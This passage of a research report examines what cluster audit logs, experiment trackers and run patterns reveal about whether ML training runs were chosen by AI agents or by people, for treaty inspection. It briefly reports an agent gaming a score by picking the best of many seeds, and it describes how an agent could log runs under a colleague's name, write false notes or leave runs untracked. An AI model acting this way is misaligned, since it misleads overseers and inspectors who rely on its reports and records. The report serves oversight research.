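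The *impersonated user* field appears when one identity asks to act as another and has permission to do so. If an agent logged in as svc-agent-03 and made the request as Mira, the event would list both identities. This is more useful to an inspector than anything in the Slurm row, but only if the laboratory has set up its agents this way. If someone gives the agent Mira's password or key instead, the event contains only Mira's name.

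### Why a controller appears as the creator

Suppose Mira creates a Job object for a training run, and an audit event records her as its creator. The Job controller then detects the new object and, according to the Kubernetes documentation on controllers, sends the API server a request to create a Pod. That request has its own audit event, which lists the controller as the user. An inspector who starts from the Pod, where the training ran, will find a program named as its creator even if Mira chose every setting by hand.

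The name recorded as a Pod's creator depends on the cluster's configuration. With one option turned on, each built-in controller has its own service account, according to Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization*. The Pod's creator would then appear as the job-controller account in the system's own namespace. With the option off, all the controllers share one credential, and the inspector sees only the name of the program that runs them. The shared credential is the default, according to the security company Trend Micro.

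The inspector therefore has to trace a Pod back to the object a user created. In a support chat archived by Rancher, a maker of Kubernetes management software, someone trying to find out who had created a Pod was told that "No named user created that pod". A controller had created it from a second object, which another controller had created from a third, and only the log entry for the third object would show the user's name. An informal chat is weak evidence of how often this happens, but Kubernetes normally works this way.

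The nightly job from the earlier examples shows how the link between a job and a person can be lost. On Kubernetes, the engineer would create a CronJob, an object that produces a new Job on a schedule. Every night, one controller creates the Job and another creates the Pod. The engineer's name appears only in the audit event for the CronJob's creation two years ago. If the laboratory keeps its audit logs for 90 days, that event has been deleted, and every remaining event about the nightly run names a controller.

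The logging policy can also split the evidence between two events. Kubernetes has a *Metadata* level, which records the user, time, verb and object of a request, and more detailed levels that also record its body. The example policy in the Kubernetes documentation logs Pods in full but has no special rule for Jobs, so a catch-all rule logs them at the Metadata level. Under that policy, the event with Mira's name would lack the details of what she asked for. Those details, such as the command that the Pod ran, would be in an event under the controller's name. An inspector would need both events and a way to connect them.

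A user may also be able to act through an agent's service account. The standard "edit" role lets a user run Pods as any service account in the same namespace (a named division of the cluster) and, according to Kubernetes, gain that account's access. Mira could start a Pod under the agent's service account, and requests from that Pod would appear to come from the agent. Besides listing the service account as the user, the audit event may identify the particular Pod that sent the request, as one in a Red Hat bug report does. If each copy of an agent ran in its own Pod, this could show which copy had submitted a job, and the inspector could then look for whoever started that Pod.

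Audit events can go missing too. When Kubernetes sends them in batches to an outside system, its default buffer holds 10,000 events and it drops any that overflow. In a stricter mode, a request fails if the server cannot log its arrival. This mode is much better for an inspector, because nobody could create a Job through the server without leaving an event. A laboratory might dislike it, since a fault in the logging system would stop its research.

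### What published cluster records contain

Several companies and one state-backed laboratory have published job records, or analyses of them, from clusters used for machine learning. These are the closest public equivalent to what an inspector would receive.

| Cluster | Period | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Philly | 75 days in late 2017 | 96,260 jobs |
| SenseTime's Helios | April to September 2020 | About 3.3 million jobs |
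| Alibaba's PAI | July and August 2020 | About 1.2 million tasks |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory's Acme | March to August 2023 | Several hundred thousand GPU jobs |
| Meta's two research clusters | 11 months, ending before 2025 | About 4 million jobs |

The first four came with data on individual jobs. The fields are mostly the familiar ones: a user, the resources, the times and a final status such as "completed" or "failed". The publishers replaced user names with codes to protect privacy, so a reader can't tell a service account such as svc-agent-03 from a person.

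The jobs look a lot like Mira's. In the Helios records, which Qinghao Hu and colleagues described in 2021, more than half of the GPU jobs used a single GPU, and the typical one lasted a few minutes. Hu and different colleagues found a median job duration of about two minutes on Acme, where researchers were developing large language models. In 2025, Apostolos Kokolis and colleagues reported that most jobs on Meta's clusters were also small, although large jobs were the most exposed to hardware failures.

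Failure was also common. Myeongjae Jeon and colleagues found in 2019 that about 30% of jobs on Philly were either stopped by their users or ended unsuccessfully, and that these jobs used more than half of the GPU time. On Acme, around 40% of jobs failed. A night of short one-GPU jobs, many of them failures, would therefore have been ordinary on these clusters before agents could run experiments on their own, so an inspector could not treat it as a sign of an agent.

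The latest of these records ends before agents were doing as much research as Anthropic and others describe in 2026, so they are little help in showing what such a cluster looks like today. They are mainly useful as a baseline for human and scripted work.

Two of the datasets included more than the standard fields. Qizhen Weng and colleagues, who published the PAI records in 2022, grouped tasks by a code computed from information such as the script and its command-line options. About 65% of the tasks belonged to groups that ran at least five times in the two months. With a code like this, an inspector can tell that two jobs ran the same thing without seeing what it was, so a laboratory worried about its secrets might accept it.

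The Acme data has a field for the type of work, such as pretraining or evaluation. On one of its two clusters, pretraining made up about 3% of jobs and 94% of GPU time. But the scheduler did not record which jobs were pretraining. The researchers worked it out from job names and how the laboratory divided up its work, which outsiders would have found much harder.

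## What experiment trackers show about the purpose of a run

Experiment trackers have fields for a run's purpose, which Acme's scheduler lacked. They can store the type of run and a note on why someone tried it, but they don't fill in either one automatically.

Two trackers with public documentation serve as examples here. Weights & Biases is a commercial product from a company of the same name, now owned by the cloud company CoreWeave. MLflow is open-source software that a laboratory can run on its own machines.

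### How a run reaches the tracker

A tracker comes with a *client library*, which is code that the training script loads. With Weights & Biases, the script starts by calling a function named init, which launches a background process that sends data to the company's website by default, according to Weights & Biases' *init()*. The script then calls a second function whenever it has a new measurement, perhaps every ten training steps. The library saves each measurement in a folder on the machine, then copies it to the company's servers or a private server. The record closes when the script signals that it has finished or exits.

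The library identifies the user by an *API key*, a secret string tied to an account. Logging in once from the command line saves the key in a file in the user's home directory, according to the Kempner Institute's guide for Harvard researchers, *Weights & Biases*. If Mira logged in months ago, her agent can use the same key without asking for it. The tracker will then list her as the author of all 120 runs, just as Slurm lists her login.

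The laboratory could give the agent a service account instead. For automated runs, Weights & Biases recommends setting the variable WANDB_USERNAME to the username of the person who triggered each run. This would restore the name that Mira's Slurm row lost when the agent had its own login. But the program that launches the run sets the variable, and the only documented condition is that the person belongs to the team, so an agent could enter the username of any of Mira's six colleagues.

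### What the tracker fills in by itself

In the table below, "written" means a person or an agent has to supply the information, in the script or on the tracker's web page.

| Field | Weights & Biases | MLflow | How it gets there |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Author | User tag | Automatic |
| Project | Project | Experiment | Written, though Weights & Biases guesses if it is missing |
| Group | Group | Parent run or a tag | Written |
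| Job type | Job type | A tag | Written |
| Tags | Tags | Tags | Written |
| Notes | Notes | A tag | Written |
| Settings | Config | Parameters | Written, though MLflow can collect some |
| Code version | Git commit | Git commit | Automatic under some conditions |
| Command | Command | Name of the launching file | Automatic |
| Host | Machine name | A tag | Automatic in Weights & Biases only |
| Parent run | None on the run page | Parent-run tag | Written |
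| Measurements | History and summary | Metrics | Written, except for figures such as GPU use |
| Output files | Files and artifacts | Output files | Mostly written |

Settings are the most important written field. Weights & Biases does not automatically record them from the training program, so a script that passes only the learning rate and batch size would leave no record of the warm-up. MLflow has an "auto logging" feature that collects parameters, measurements and models from supported software, but someone has to add a line of code to turn it on.

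The documentation is inconsistent about when trackers record the code version. Weights & Biases' *How can I save the git commit associated with my run?* says the commit is saved automatically for any script run inside a folder managed by Git, the usual version-control software. The company's logging overview says to turn on a code-saving option first. An older version of MLflow's documentation describes commit recording only for runs launched in MLflow's own project format.

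The commit that a tracker records also leaves out any uncommitted changes to the code. If the agent had changed the warm-up and started the forty-seventh run without committing the change, the tracker would show the forty-sixth run's commit. Weights & Biases can save uncommitted changes to a file, but users can turn this off.

Even the automatic fields can be wrong or missing. Weights & Biases' *Environment variables* describes one variable that replaces the machine's name with any text the user chooses, and another that stops the library from looking for a commit. In *No Default logging of system tags*, ElisonSherton reported that MLflow runs created through a lower-level programming interface had their measurements but not their automatic tags. Nobody answered the post, so it may describe one user's mistake. An agent that writes its own logging code could make the same mistake.

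### Three meanings of "why"

An inspector who asks why a run took place could be asking about its *tested change*, its *hypothesis* or its *programme*. The tested change is how the run differs from the runs it will be compared with. The hypothesis is the reason for expecting that change to matter. The programme is the larger effort that the result is meant to help.

The forty-seventh run tested a warm-up of 200 steps instead of 100. The hypothesis was that training began too abruptly and a gentler start would help. The run belonged to a programme of work on either a small model that the laboratory sells or a training method meant for its largest system.

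| Meaning | Fields that can hold it | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Tested change | Settings, code version, command | Structured, but visible only by comparing runs |
| Hypothesis | Notes | Free text |
| Programme | Project, group, job type, tags, notes | Labels or free text, with no fixed list |

The tested change is the easiest part of a run's purpose to recover. If the settings of two runs differ in one line, that line is very probably what somebody was testing. The inspector has to choose the right pair of runs, though. The agent may have meant to compare the forty-seventh run with the first run of the night, and it could have changed the batch size as well between the two.

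The notes are usually the only place to record a hypothesis. Weights & Biases compares them to commit messages and describes them as a place for details that help users recall a run's "purpose or setup". Its sample notes include "tweak baseline" and, on another page, "Smaller learning rate, more regularization." Both describe a change but give no reason to expect anything from it, so a researcher could follow these examples on every run without ever recording a hypothesis.

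Several fields can record the programme a run belongs to, but all of them are optional. If nobody names the project, the Weights & Biases library derives a name from the code folder or program file, or uses "uncategorized" if it can't. Suggested job types such as "train" and "eval" would apply equally to a small commercial model and a test of a frontier training method. The sample tags include "paper1", which would help only an inspector who already knew what the first paper was about. Both trackers currently accept any text the laboratory enters, though a treaty could require a category from a fixed list.

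MLflow's parent-run tag shows more precisely which runs belong together. MLflow's documentation includes an example script that opens a parent run and then a child run for each of three parameter values. An inspector could use the tag to find the other two child runs from any one of them, but the parent run could still have an uninformative name and no note.

Sometimes an inspector can identify the programme behind a run only later. If the laboratory trains a much larger model in December with the same change to its warm-up, the inspector has a reason to think that Mira's overnight runs contributed to it. This check is practical because settings are searchable. But two teams could easily choose the same warm-up length independently, so the check would work better for an unusual change to the code.

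### How much to trust notes and tags

It is unclear how often researchers fill in these fields, and habits probably differ from team to team. Gaps are likely, because Weights & Biases lets a run start with the notes, tags, group and job type all blank, and generates a random two-word name if nobody supplies one.

An inspector could measure how often a laboratory annotates its runs by drawing 500 at random and counting those with notes. Counting the notes that give a reason would matter more. Suppose 300 of the runs have a note and 60 of those notes explain why somebody expected the change to work. The laboratory could truthfully say it annotates 60% of its runs, but only 12% have a recorded hypothesis.

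Researchers currently have little reason to write false notes, because only they and their colleagues read them. Under a treaty, someone with the power to stop the work would read them too. A laboratory might then put its frontier experiments in a project called small-lm and tag them "product". False labels would make runs harder for its own staff to find, but a private list of code names would solve most of that problem. Settings are harder to falsify, because researchers need accurate ones to compare and repeat their runs.

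### The forty-seventh run in the tracker

Suppose the laboratory uses Weights & Biases, and Mira's training script sends it the full settings and the Slurm job number. The agent has instructions to fill in a name, tags and notes. An invented entry for the forty-seventh run might look like this.

| Field | Value | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Author | mira | Tracker, from her API key |
| Project | small-lm | Training script |
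| Run ID | k3v9xq2m | Tracker |
| Name | warmup200 | Agent |
| Group | lower-error-oct-06 | Agent |
| Job type | train | Training script |
| Tags | warmup, pretraining | Agent |
| Notes | Error falls too slowly in the first minutes, perhaps because the early steps are too large. Doubling the warm-up to 200 steps to see if a gentler start helps. | Agent |
| Config | warmup_steps: 200, learning_rate: 0.0003, batch_size: 64, seed: 1, slurm_job_id: 8812047 | Training script |
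| Git commit | 9f3c1ae | Tracker |
| Command | python train.py warmup200.yaml | Tracker |
| Host | gpu-112 | Tracker |
| Start time | 2026-10-06, 23:20:31 | Tracker |
| Runtime | 19 minutes 20 seconds | Tracker |
| Summary | Final error: 3.41 | Training script |
| Artifacts | Checkpoint file | Training script |

The accounting row gave only indirect evidence of the experiment, but the tracker's config records the actual warm-up. If the forty-sixth run's config differs only in its job number and its warm-up of 100 steps, the tested change is clear. The commit identifies the exact code, and the note gives the hypothesis. The agent or Mira would have looked at the final error, 3.41 against perhaps 3.43 for the run before, when choosing the forty-eighth run.

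The job number connects this entry to the accounting row. Weights & Biases' *View a specific run in a project* describes more than twenty fields on a run's page, but not a Slurm job number, so the laboratory has to add it to the config. Matching by machine and start time would work for most jobs, but it might fail when a machine with eight GPUs starts several of Mira's runs in the same minute.

The tracker entry does not show which programme the run belonged to, because "small-lm" and "pretraining" fit both a commercial small model and a test for a larger one. The author field adds no information beyond the User field in the accounting row, since both come from Mira's credentials.

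### Why a good note does not show who had the idea

The note in this entry is clear and plausible, but an inspector can't tell from it who thought of the experiment. Suppose Mira's prompt had been: "Lower the error. I suspect the early steps are too large, so try doubling the warm-up." The agent could have turned her suggestion into the same note. It could also have found the idea in a colleague's run, or picked 200 steps for no particular reason and written a justification afterwards.

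The run page also doesn't show who wrote the note. It lists Mira as the run's creator whether she typed the note, dictated it or never saw it. Adding a name to the text would not help much, because an agent can write "Mira suggested this" even if she didn't.

A detailed note on a 20-minute run is some evidence that an agent typed it, since hardly anyone writes two careful sentences about so short a run. But the note does not settle the prior-specification test, because Mira might reasonably design an experiment herself and ask the agent to document it. Her best-documented experiments would then look like the agent's work, while a run that the agent chose and nobody annotated would look like hers.

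The note is still useful because an inspector can check parts of it. According to the note, the error fell too slowly in the first minutes of earlier runs, and the tracker has the curves for those runs. If the curves show a fast drop, the note is mistaken or invented; otherwise, the stated reason is at least a real one. The inspector can also take the word "warm-up" from the note and search for it in the session transcript, where it will first appear in either Mira's instructions or the agent's reply.

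### Agents that use the tracker themselves

An agent does not need special access to create tracker entries, because the training script creates them. The agent can also read entries through official tools. Weights & Biases' *Use the W&B MCP Server* explains how to connect coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex to the tracker through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI agents call outside software. The agent logs in with an API key. One tool compares the settings and results of two runs, and another checks whether a run has gone wrong and suggests what to do.

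Most of the tools only read data, but one creates written reports and another saves the results of an analysis as a new run, which can inflate a count of experiments. If Mira's agent saved ten analyses during the night, the tracker would list 130 runs, although the cluster had trained only 120 models. The job type might distinguish the analyses from the training runs, if the agent filled it in.

Some agent software also comes with instructions for using a tracker, such as *Weights And Biases*, a guide to logging experiments that Nous Research installs by default with its Hermes agent. An agent that follows such instructions on every run may leave a more complete record than a hurried researcher would, including for experiments the researcher designed.

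### Missing, edited and deleted entries

A run can finish normally without appearing in the tracker. Weights & Biases has an *offline* mode, which saves data on the machine for later upload, and a *disabled* mode, which makes the library's functions do nothing. The training script works the same way in both. By default, the library also switches to offline mode if the user has not logged in.

Suppose the scheduler's accounting database has 120 jobs for Mira's night and the tracker has 113 entries. The seven missing runs may have crashed before calling init, which would not be unusual on a cluster where many jobs fail. The agent may also have worked offline for an hour and never uploaded the results, or somebody may have deleted the entries. The tracker's run IDs are short codes such as "n67z9ude" rather than sequential numbers, so the inspector needs the scheduler's records to see that entries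 are missing.

People can edit some of the entries that do exist. A Weights & Biases user can change notes and tags on the web page after a run has ended, so the note on the forty-seventh run could date from the next morning, when the result was known. Settings are better protected during the run, because the library reports an error if a script tries to overwrite one, unless the user has allowed changes. In notebooks (documents that mix code and text), changes are allowed by default. A newer feature, still in beta, lets a user cut a run's history at a chosen step and continue recording from there. This has a legitimate use after a failed stretch of training, but it removes the measurements after that step from the run's history.

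MLflow's tags can change too. *Tracking*, a programmer's personal notes on MLflow, gives one command for setting and changing them, apparently including built-in tags. MLflow also keeps *traces*, which are step-by-step records of what an AI application did. According to *Attach custom tags and metadata*, Databricks' guide for its hosted version of MLflow, a trace's tags can change at any time, but its metadata becomes permanent after logging. That metadata can still be false when it is logged, because users can override the values that MLflow fills in automatically, such as the name of the script, as Databricks also explains.

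Weights & Biases' *How can I recover deleted runs?* says users can restore a deleted run from the web page within seven days. After that, the folder the library wrote on the machine may still hold the data if nobody has cleared the disk.

Weights & Biases also offers audit logs, which list updates and deletions with the time and the user responsible. If Mira changed a note at 9 a.m. the next day, the log could show that she updated a run in small-lm. It would not show which run she updated or what the note used to say, because the published list of log fields doesn't include a run ID or the old or new text. Creating a run is not on the list of logged actions.

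On the company's shared cloud, only enterprise customers can access these audit logs, and one request returns at most seven days of them. A customer that hosts the software itself gets a copy every ten minutes in its own storage and decides how long to keep it. The documentation reminds customers covered by US health-privacy law to keep audit logs for at least six years where nobody can alter or delete them, and an inspector would want similar retention and protection.

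### Who holds the records

When a laboratory sends records of its runs to an outside company, the company holds a copy that the laboratory does not directly control. Laboratory staff can still edit and delete entries through the product, but they cannot rewrite the company's database. An inspector could ask the company for its copy and audit logs and compare them with what the laboratory hands over. Two recent acquisitions affect how often that will be possible.

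In December 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced an agreement to buy Neptune, a tracker built for training large models. Neptune had already worked with OpenAI on tools to compare "thousands of runs", and OpenAI's chief scientist said he planned to integrate the tools "deep into our training stack". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buys Polish Startup Neptune to Improve AI Modeling* (2025) reported that OpenAI had used Neptune for more than a year and intended to wind down access for other users. Neptune's public services would end by 5 March 2026, according to its *Press Kit*, and it offered customers tools to export their data.

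Under that plan, the company that runs the experiments also owns the software that records them. It could add a field for the agent that chose each run without having to request it from a vendor. It could also remove a field or shorten how long records are kept, and an inspector could not get a second copy from a separate vendor. An inspector looking for 2025 runs by Neptune's other customers may find only what those customers chose to export.

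CoreWeave, which rents out computing for AI, completed its purchase of the experiment-tracking company Weights & Biases in May 2025 (CoreWeave, 2025). If a customer uses both services, one company could hold both its machine records and its experiment records. This would make it much easier to match a job with its tracker entry. However, CoreWeave would be a less independent source than two separate companies, since it has a commercial interest in keeping the customer.

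The change of owner makes little difference to laboratories that host Weights & Biases themselves. CoreWeave promised that customers could keep any deployment option, and when Weights & Biases moved its sign-in page to a CoreWeave address, it told self-hosted customers that nothing changed for them. These laboratories keep their records on their own servers, so an inspector would have to get the records from the laboratory.

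A laboratory may also use more than one tracker. When CoreWeave announced its purchase of Weights & Biases, it listed OpenAI, Meta and Cohere among the companies that relied on the product as their "system of record". The list was promotional, but if it and Bloomberg's report are both accurate, OpenAI was using Weights & Biases and Neptune at the same time. An inspector who asked for "the tracker" could receive a complete export of one and never learn that the other existed.

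The public documentation is only a rough guide to what a laboratory builds for itself. In-house trackers probably record settings, measurements and some kind of notes, because researchers need those to compare runs. They may also have features that no vendor sells, such as a link from each run to the agent's transcript, or they may lack an audit log. The inspector could ask for a list of the fields, then have a researcher and an agent each launch a small test run and compare the two entries.

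## Telling agent-led runs from sweeps and human work by their pattern

The records of a single run rarely show who chose it. But Mira's agent launched 120 runs in one night, and an inspector can study them as a series. Sweep programs, agents and people work differently, so they could leave different patterns in the settings, the code and the submission times.

### How sweep programs choose runs

*Grid search* tries every combination of the values listed for each setting. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) used a small grid search to tune a program that sorts computing jobs. For one version, they tested all 12 combinations of three values of one setting and four of another, each on ten different splits of the data. That makes 120 short trainings, as many as Mira's agent launched, and anyone could have listed them all in advance.

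*Random search* draws settings by chance, so it tries more values of each setting than a grid does for the same number of runs. This helps when only one or two settings matter much.

After each run or batch of runs, *Bayesian optimisation* uses the results to fit a statistical model that predicts the error from the settings. It then tries settings for which the predicted error is low or the prediction is very uncertain.

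*Hyperband* saves compute by stopping weak runs early. It might train 81 models for one minute each, then continue the best 27 to three minutes, the best 9 to nine minutes, and so on. Models with good settings sometimes improve slowly at first, so Hyperband repeats the process with fewer models and a longer first stage.

*Population-based training* trains a group of models in parallel. At intervals, it replaces the weakest models with copies of the strongest and makes small random changes to the copies' settings. A run can therefore finish with a different learning rate from the one it started with.

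A person can leave any of these programs running overnight. Bayesian optimisation, Hyperband and population-based training react to results using formulas that someone fixed in advance. A full sweep log contains the formula and all its inputs. If Mira had written a 120-run sweep instead of using the agent, the log would look like this:

| Part of the log | Mira's sweep |
|---|---|
| Search space | Six learning rates, five batch sizes, four warm-up lengths |
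| Rule | Grid search: every combination once |
| Objective | Lowest final error |
| Stopping rule | Stop after the 120th combination |
| Child runs | IDs of the 120 runs, with their settings and results |

This log allows a strong check, because an inspector can apply the rule to the search space and see whether it produces the same 120 runs. For a grid, that only means listing the combinations. For Bayesian optimisation, the inspector would also need the program's random seed and the order in which the results arrived. If the recomputed runs match the recorded ones, the rule accounts for every choice of settings. The check is much weaker if somebody wrote the log after the runs, because almost any set of runs fits some rule.

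### An agent loop that rewrites the code

Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) is a small public example of an agent-led series of runs. Karpathy, an AI researcher and OpenAI co-founder, built it around three files. One contains a person's instructions to the agent. Another prepares the data and scores the results, and nobody changes it. The agent edits the third, which holds the whole model and its training procedure.

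The agent changes the code, trains the model for five minutes on one GPU and checks the score. It keeps the change if the score improved, discards it otherwise, and tries something else. Karpathy expects about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 while the user sleeps.

According to *Autoresearch - In-Depth Codebase Guide*, a third party's notes on the project, the agent commits each change before running it. If the score does not improve, the agent resets the code to the previous version and writes "discard" in a results file. The reset removes the failed attempt from the code's main history, which then shows a string of successes, so an inspector would need the results file to learn about the failures.

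An inspector could not recompute this series from a rule, because it has no search space. The agent could double the number of layers in one run and rewrite the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the model during training) in the next. A person set the instructions, the time limit and the scoring metric, but not the content of any run.

### Nine agents on one problem

Anthropic's April project on supervising stronger models produced a more complicated series. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues scored each method by the share of a performance gap it recovered. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if trained on correct answers.

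Two people spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 in five days, at about $22 per agent-hour. Each training run took less than two hours because the models were small.

The contest somewhat favored the agents, because they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked and so were partly tuning their methods to the test. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, two areas the agents had not used to develop it.

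The researchers gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas. In a follow-up project on faults in a model's behaviour, Anthropic found that 98% of the methods its agents proposed against sycophancy (a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear) used one published technique. A long series of similar runs may therefore come from agents rather than a sweep.

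Some of the agents' work looked even more like a sweep. In an extreme case, an agent trained with many random seeds, picked the model with the best score and used it to train the next generation of models. The job records would resemble those of population-based training, although the agent devised the procedure itself. Wen and colleagues count this as gaming the score.

Wen and colleagues kept the agents' forum posts and copies of their code outside the agents' workspaces, so that no agent could delete them by accident. They also note that agents record their failed ideas by default, whereas people usually publish only what worked. An inspector with access to such logs would need to infer much less from patterns.

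### Three short series

The inspector may have only the runs' settings, commits and times. The table below shows invented runs, six each from a sweep, an agent and a person. Each run takes 20 minutes.

| Run | Sweep | Agent | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22:00, warm-up 50 | 22:00, no change | 09:40, no change |
| 2 | 22:00, warm-up 100 | 22:23, warm-up 200 | 10:30, warm-up 200 |
| 3 | 22:00, warm-up 200 | 22:46, warm-up 400 | 11:15, warm-up 400 |
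| 4 | 22:00, warm-up 400 | 23:09, warm-up 200, code edited to start from smaller weights | 14:05, warm-up 200, code edited to start from smaller weights |
| 5 | 22:00, warm-up 800 | 23:32, run 4 with a new seed | 16:20, run 4 with a new seed |
| 6 | 22:00, warm-up 1,200 | 23:55, code edited to drop very short texts | 17:30, code edited to drop very short texts |

The sweep is easy to pick out because its six runs start together, use the same code and differ in one setting, which increases through a list of values. The agent and the person both return to a warm-up of 200 after trying 400, presumably because 400 did worse. Both then edit the code.

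The agent and the person also run the same six experiments. This is a little artificial, but both would have read the same papers and seen the same error curves, so their choices could easily overlap. They differ only in the gap between runs, which is three minutes for the agent and anywhere from 25 minutes to more than two hours for the person.

### Search spaces fixed in advance

A sweep log shows that a search space existed, but an agent can define a search space as easily as a person can. At 2 a.m., Mira's agent might decide to try six learning rates with five batch sizes and start a grid search of 30 runs. All 30 would be agent-initiated because the agent chose their settings. The log would have the same form as one from a sweep Mira set up herself, and both would show her credentials.

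Agents already use sweeps in this way. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) describes two agents, one running on Claude Opus and the other on Gemini 2.5 Pro, that spent 27 days looking for a better way to detect collisions in dashcam videos. In each cycle, an agent proposed three to five designs, and an ordinary sweep program expanded the promising ones into variants, for a total of about 25 candidates.

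At least 80% of the candidates in this agent-led project came directly from a sweep program. An inspector who treated every sweep as human work would misclassify most of them. The agents chose the designs that the program varied, so the sweep runs are probably best classed as agent-initiated too.

Li's table of the five best results lists the origin of each, which would be very useful to an inspector. Four are marked as the language model's and one as the sweep's. The rest of the record is less complete. Of the 10,469 experiments the system completed, only 1,337 had settings that Li could fully read for the main analyses, because earlier ones used older file formats. Li is the only author and appears to have built the software, so the claims about the agents' performance need independent checking.

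An agent can also produce runs that resemble a sweep without working from a list. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one environment setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible. In the job records, those tests might look like a grid search over environment settings, although Claude chose each test as it went.

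### A language model that only suggests settings

A sweep program can also get the next values from a language model. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues tested this on Karpathy's training code in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026). They extracted 14 settings from the code automatically, chose a range for each by hand, and gave each of nine search methods 24 hours of GPU training time.

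In one method, the language model reads the earlier results and returns values for the 14 settings. The surrounding program does everything else, and the model cannot edit the code. The model therefore plays the same role as the formula in Bayesian optimisation. Like random search runs, these runs seem human-directed because a person fixed the possible values. This argument weakens as the ranges widen. Ferreira and colleagues let the depth of the trained model vary from 4 to 24, which covers quite different models.

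They also measured how much each method changed the settings from one trial to the next. The table shows some of their results. All the methods in it that use a language model use the same 27-billion-parameter one.

| What chose the settings | Average step | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 1.38 | 56% |
| Bayesian optimisation with a language model making the predictions | 1.22 | 48% |
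| CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm | 0.58 | 16% |
| TPE, a form of Bayesian optimisation | 0.41 | 11% |
| CMA-ES, with a language model revising 30% of trials | 0.34 | 15% |
| Language model alone | 0.06 | 1% |

Step size seems to depend on how the software uses the language model, so an inspector can't rely on small steps to identify one. The language model working alone took very small steps, but a language model inside Bayesian optimisation moved almost as far as random search. The mixture of a language model with CMA-ES took steps close in size to those of TPE, which uses no language model.

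Recomputing the runs would be a better check. The researchers set the language model so that chance affected its answers, so asking it again would probably give different values. An inspector who could reproduce the TPE trials but not the language model's would have some evidence of where the values came from, but not of whether a person or an agent had set up the search.

Methods that combine a language model with a classical algorithm may become common, because they work well. Claude and CMA-ES together gave the best result. TPE, a classical algorithm, beat every language model that worked without one, although Claude Opus 4.6 came very close when it could edit the code.

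### Code edits and reactions to results

Code changes between runs are good evidence against an ordinary sweep, which normally varies only the settings, but they do little to distinguish agents from human researchers, who also edit code often. Unchanged code doesn't rule out an agent either. The agents in Li's project worked mainly by writing settings files, which the system used to build and train the models.

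How often the code is edited may be more informative. Karpathy's agent would commit about 100 changes in a night, each made after seeing the previous result. A person could not keep that up for eight hours. But a person could write 20 versions of the code during the day and queue them to run overnight, and an inspector would have to check the commit times to distinguish this from an agent's work.

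Agents, people and Bayesian optimisation all choose runs in response to earlier results, while grid and random search do not. The kind of response might help tell the first three apart. If training fails because the error suddenly becomes infinite, Bayesian optimisation only records a bad score and tries other settings. Wen and colleagues point out that an agent can read the training log, diagnose the fault, repair it and run the same idea again. A competent researcher would do the same, so this response doesn't distinguish agents from people.

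### Timing and parallelism

The number and length of runs are very weak evidence of who chose them. In 24 hours of training time, TPE completed about 317 trials and Claude Opus 4.6, which edited the code, completed about 302. Every trial had the same five-minute limit on one GPU, so an accounting database would show two nearly identical sets of jobs.

The pause between the end of one run and the submission of the next is a better clue. Ferreira and colleagues left the language model's thinking time out of their comparison, but it would appear in the submission times. A sweep program might need less than a second, an agent a few minutes, and a person much longer. This works only if runs happen one at a time. With ten GPUs in use, some run ends every two minutes, and the inspector can't tell which result led to the next submission.

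Jobs running overnight are weak evidence of an agent, because people have always left jobs to run overnight. Gaps in activity don't show that a person was in charge either. In Li's project, the agents did not stop at night, but the GPUs were training only about 31% of the time because of scheduling gaps and other work such as evaluation.

Parallelism is also becoming less useful for telling agents from sweeps. A grid search can start all its runs at once, while Karpathy's agent makes one change at a time. But Anthropic had nine agents working in parallel in April, and Fortune (2026) reported that Karpathy wants many agents to explore different experiments together, like "a research community" instead of one student.

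Together, the clues can identify many sweeps, especially if the inspector can recompute them from a log. They are much worse at separating agents from people, and they cannot show who set up a sweep.

### Classifiers that recognise what a chip is doing

An inspector with millions of runs to examine would want to automate the search. Researchers have built classifiers that recognise what a chip is computing from measurements such as its power draw, without seeing the code.

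Tang and colleagues ran and labelled 3,430 jobs on a cluster at MIT, each training one of 26 neural-network designs. They built classifiers to identify the design from about one minute of seven measurements from each GPU, including temperature, memory use and power. Their best *random forest*, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, was right 93% of the time when the minute came from the middle of the job. The same method was right 82% of the time on the first minute. The researchers suggest that accuracy was lower there because many programs start with the same steps, such as loading data.

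They wanted to help operators match jobs to machines, while Rahman and Tajdari (2026) wrote *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* with treaties in mind. Rahman and Tajdari collected readings from 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia GPU. 867 of the runs trained a model, 352 used a finished model (*inference*), and 185 did other work, such as mining cryptocurrency or rendering video.

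Rahman and Tajdari's classifier told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, and wrongly flagged about 3% of the work that was not training. Almost half of the training runs were attempts to disguise training as other work. When they tested the classifier on kinds of disguise it had not been trained on, its accuracy averaged about 92%, but ranged from 43% to 87% on the most difficult workloads. They assume the hardware stops the chip's owner from faking the readings.

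Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoid that assumption by measuring the hardware with an external electrical probe. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models it was not trained on.

These classifiers could help an inspector find undeclared training, but everyone already agrees that Mira's forty-seventh run was training. They can't show whether she or the agent picked its warm-up of 200 steps, because the chip executes the same program either way. The power readings would be the same apart from ordinary noise, even with a more sensitive probe.

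### What a test of origin would need

All three groups labelled their data by what the chip was computing. To build a classifier that identifies who chose a run, researchers would need runs labelled by who chose them, along with their settings, code changes and submission times.

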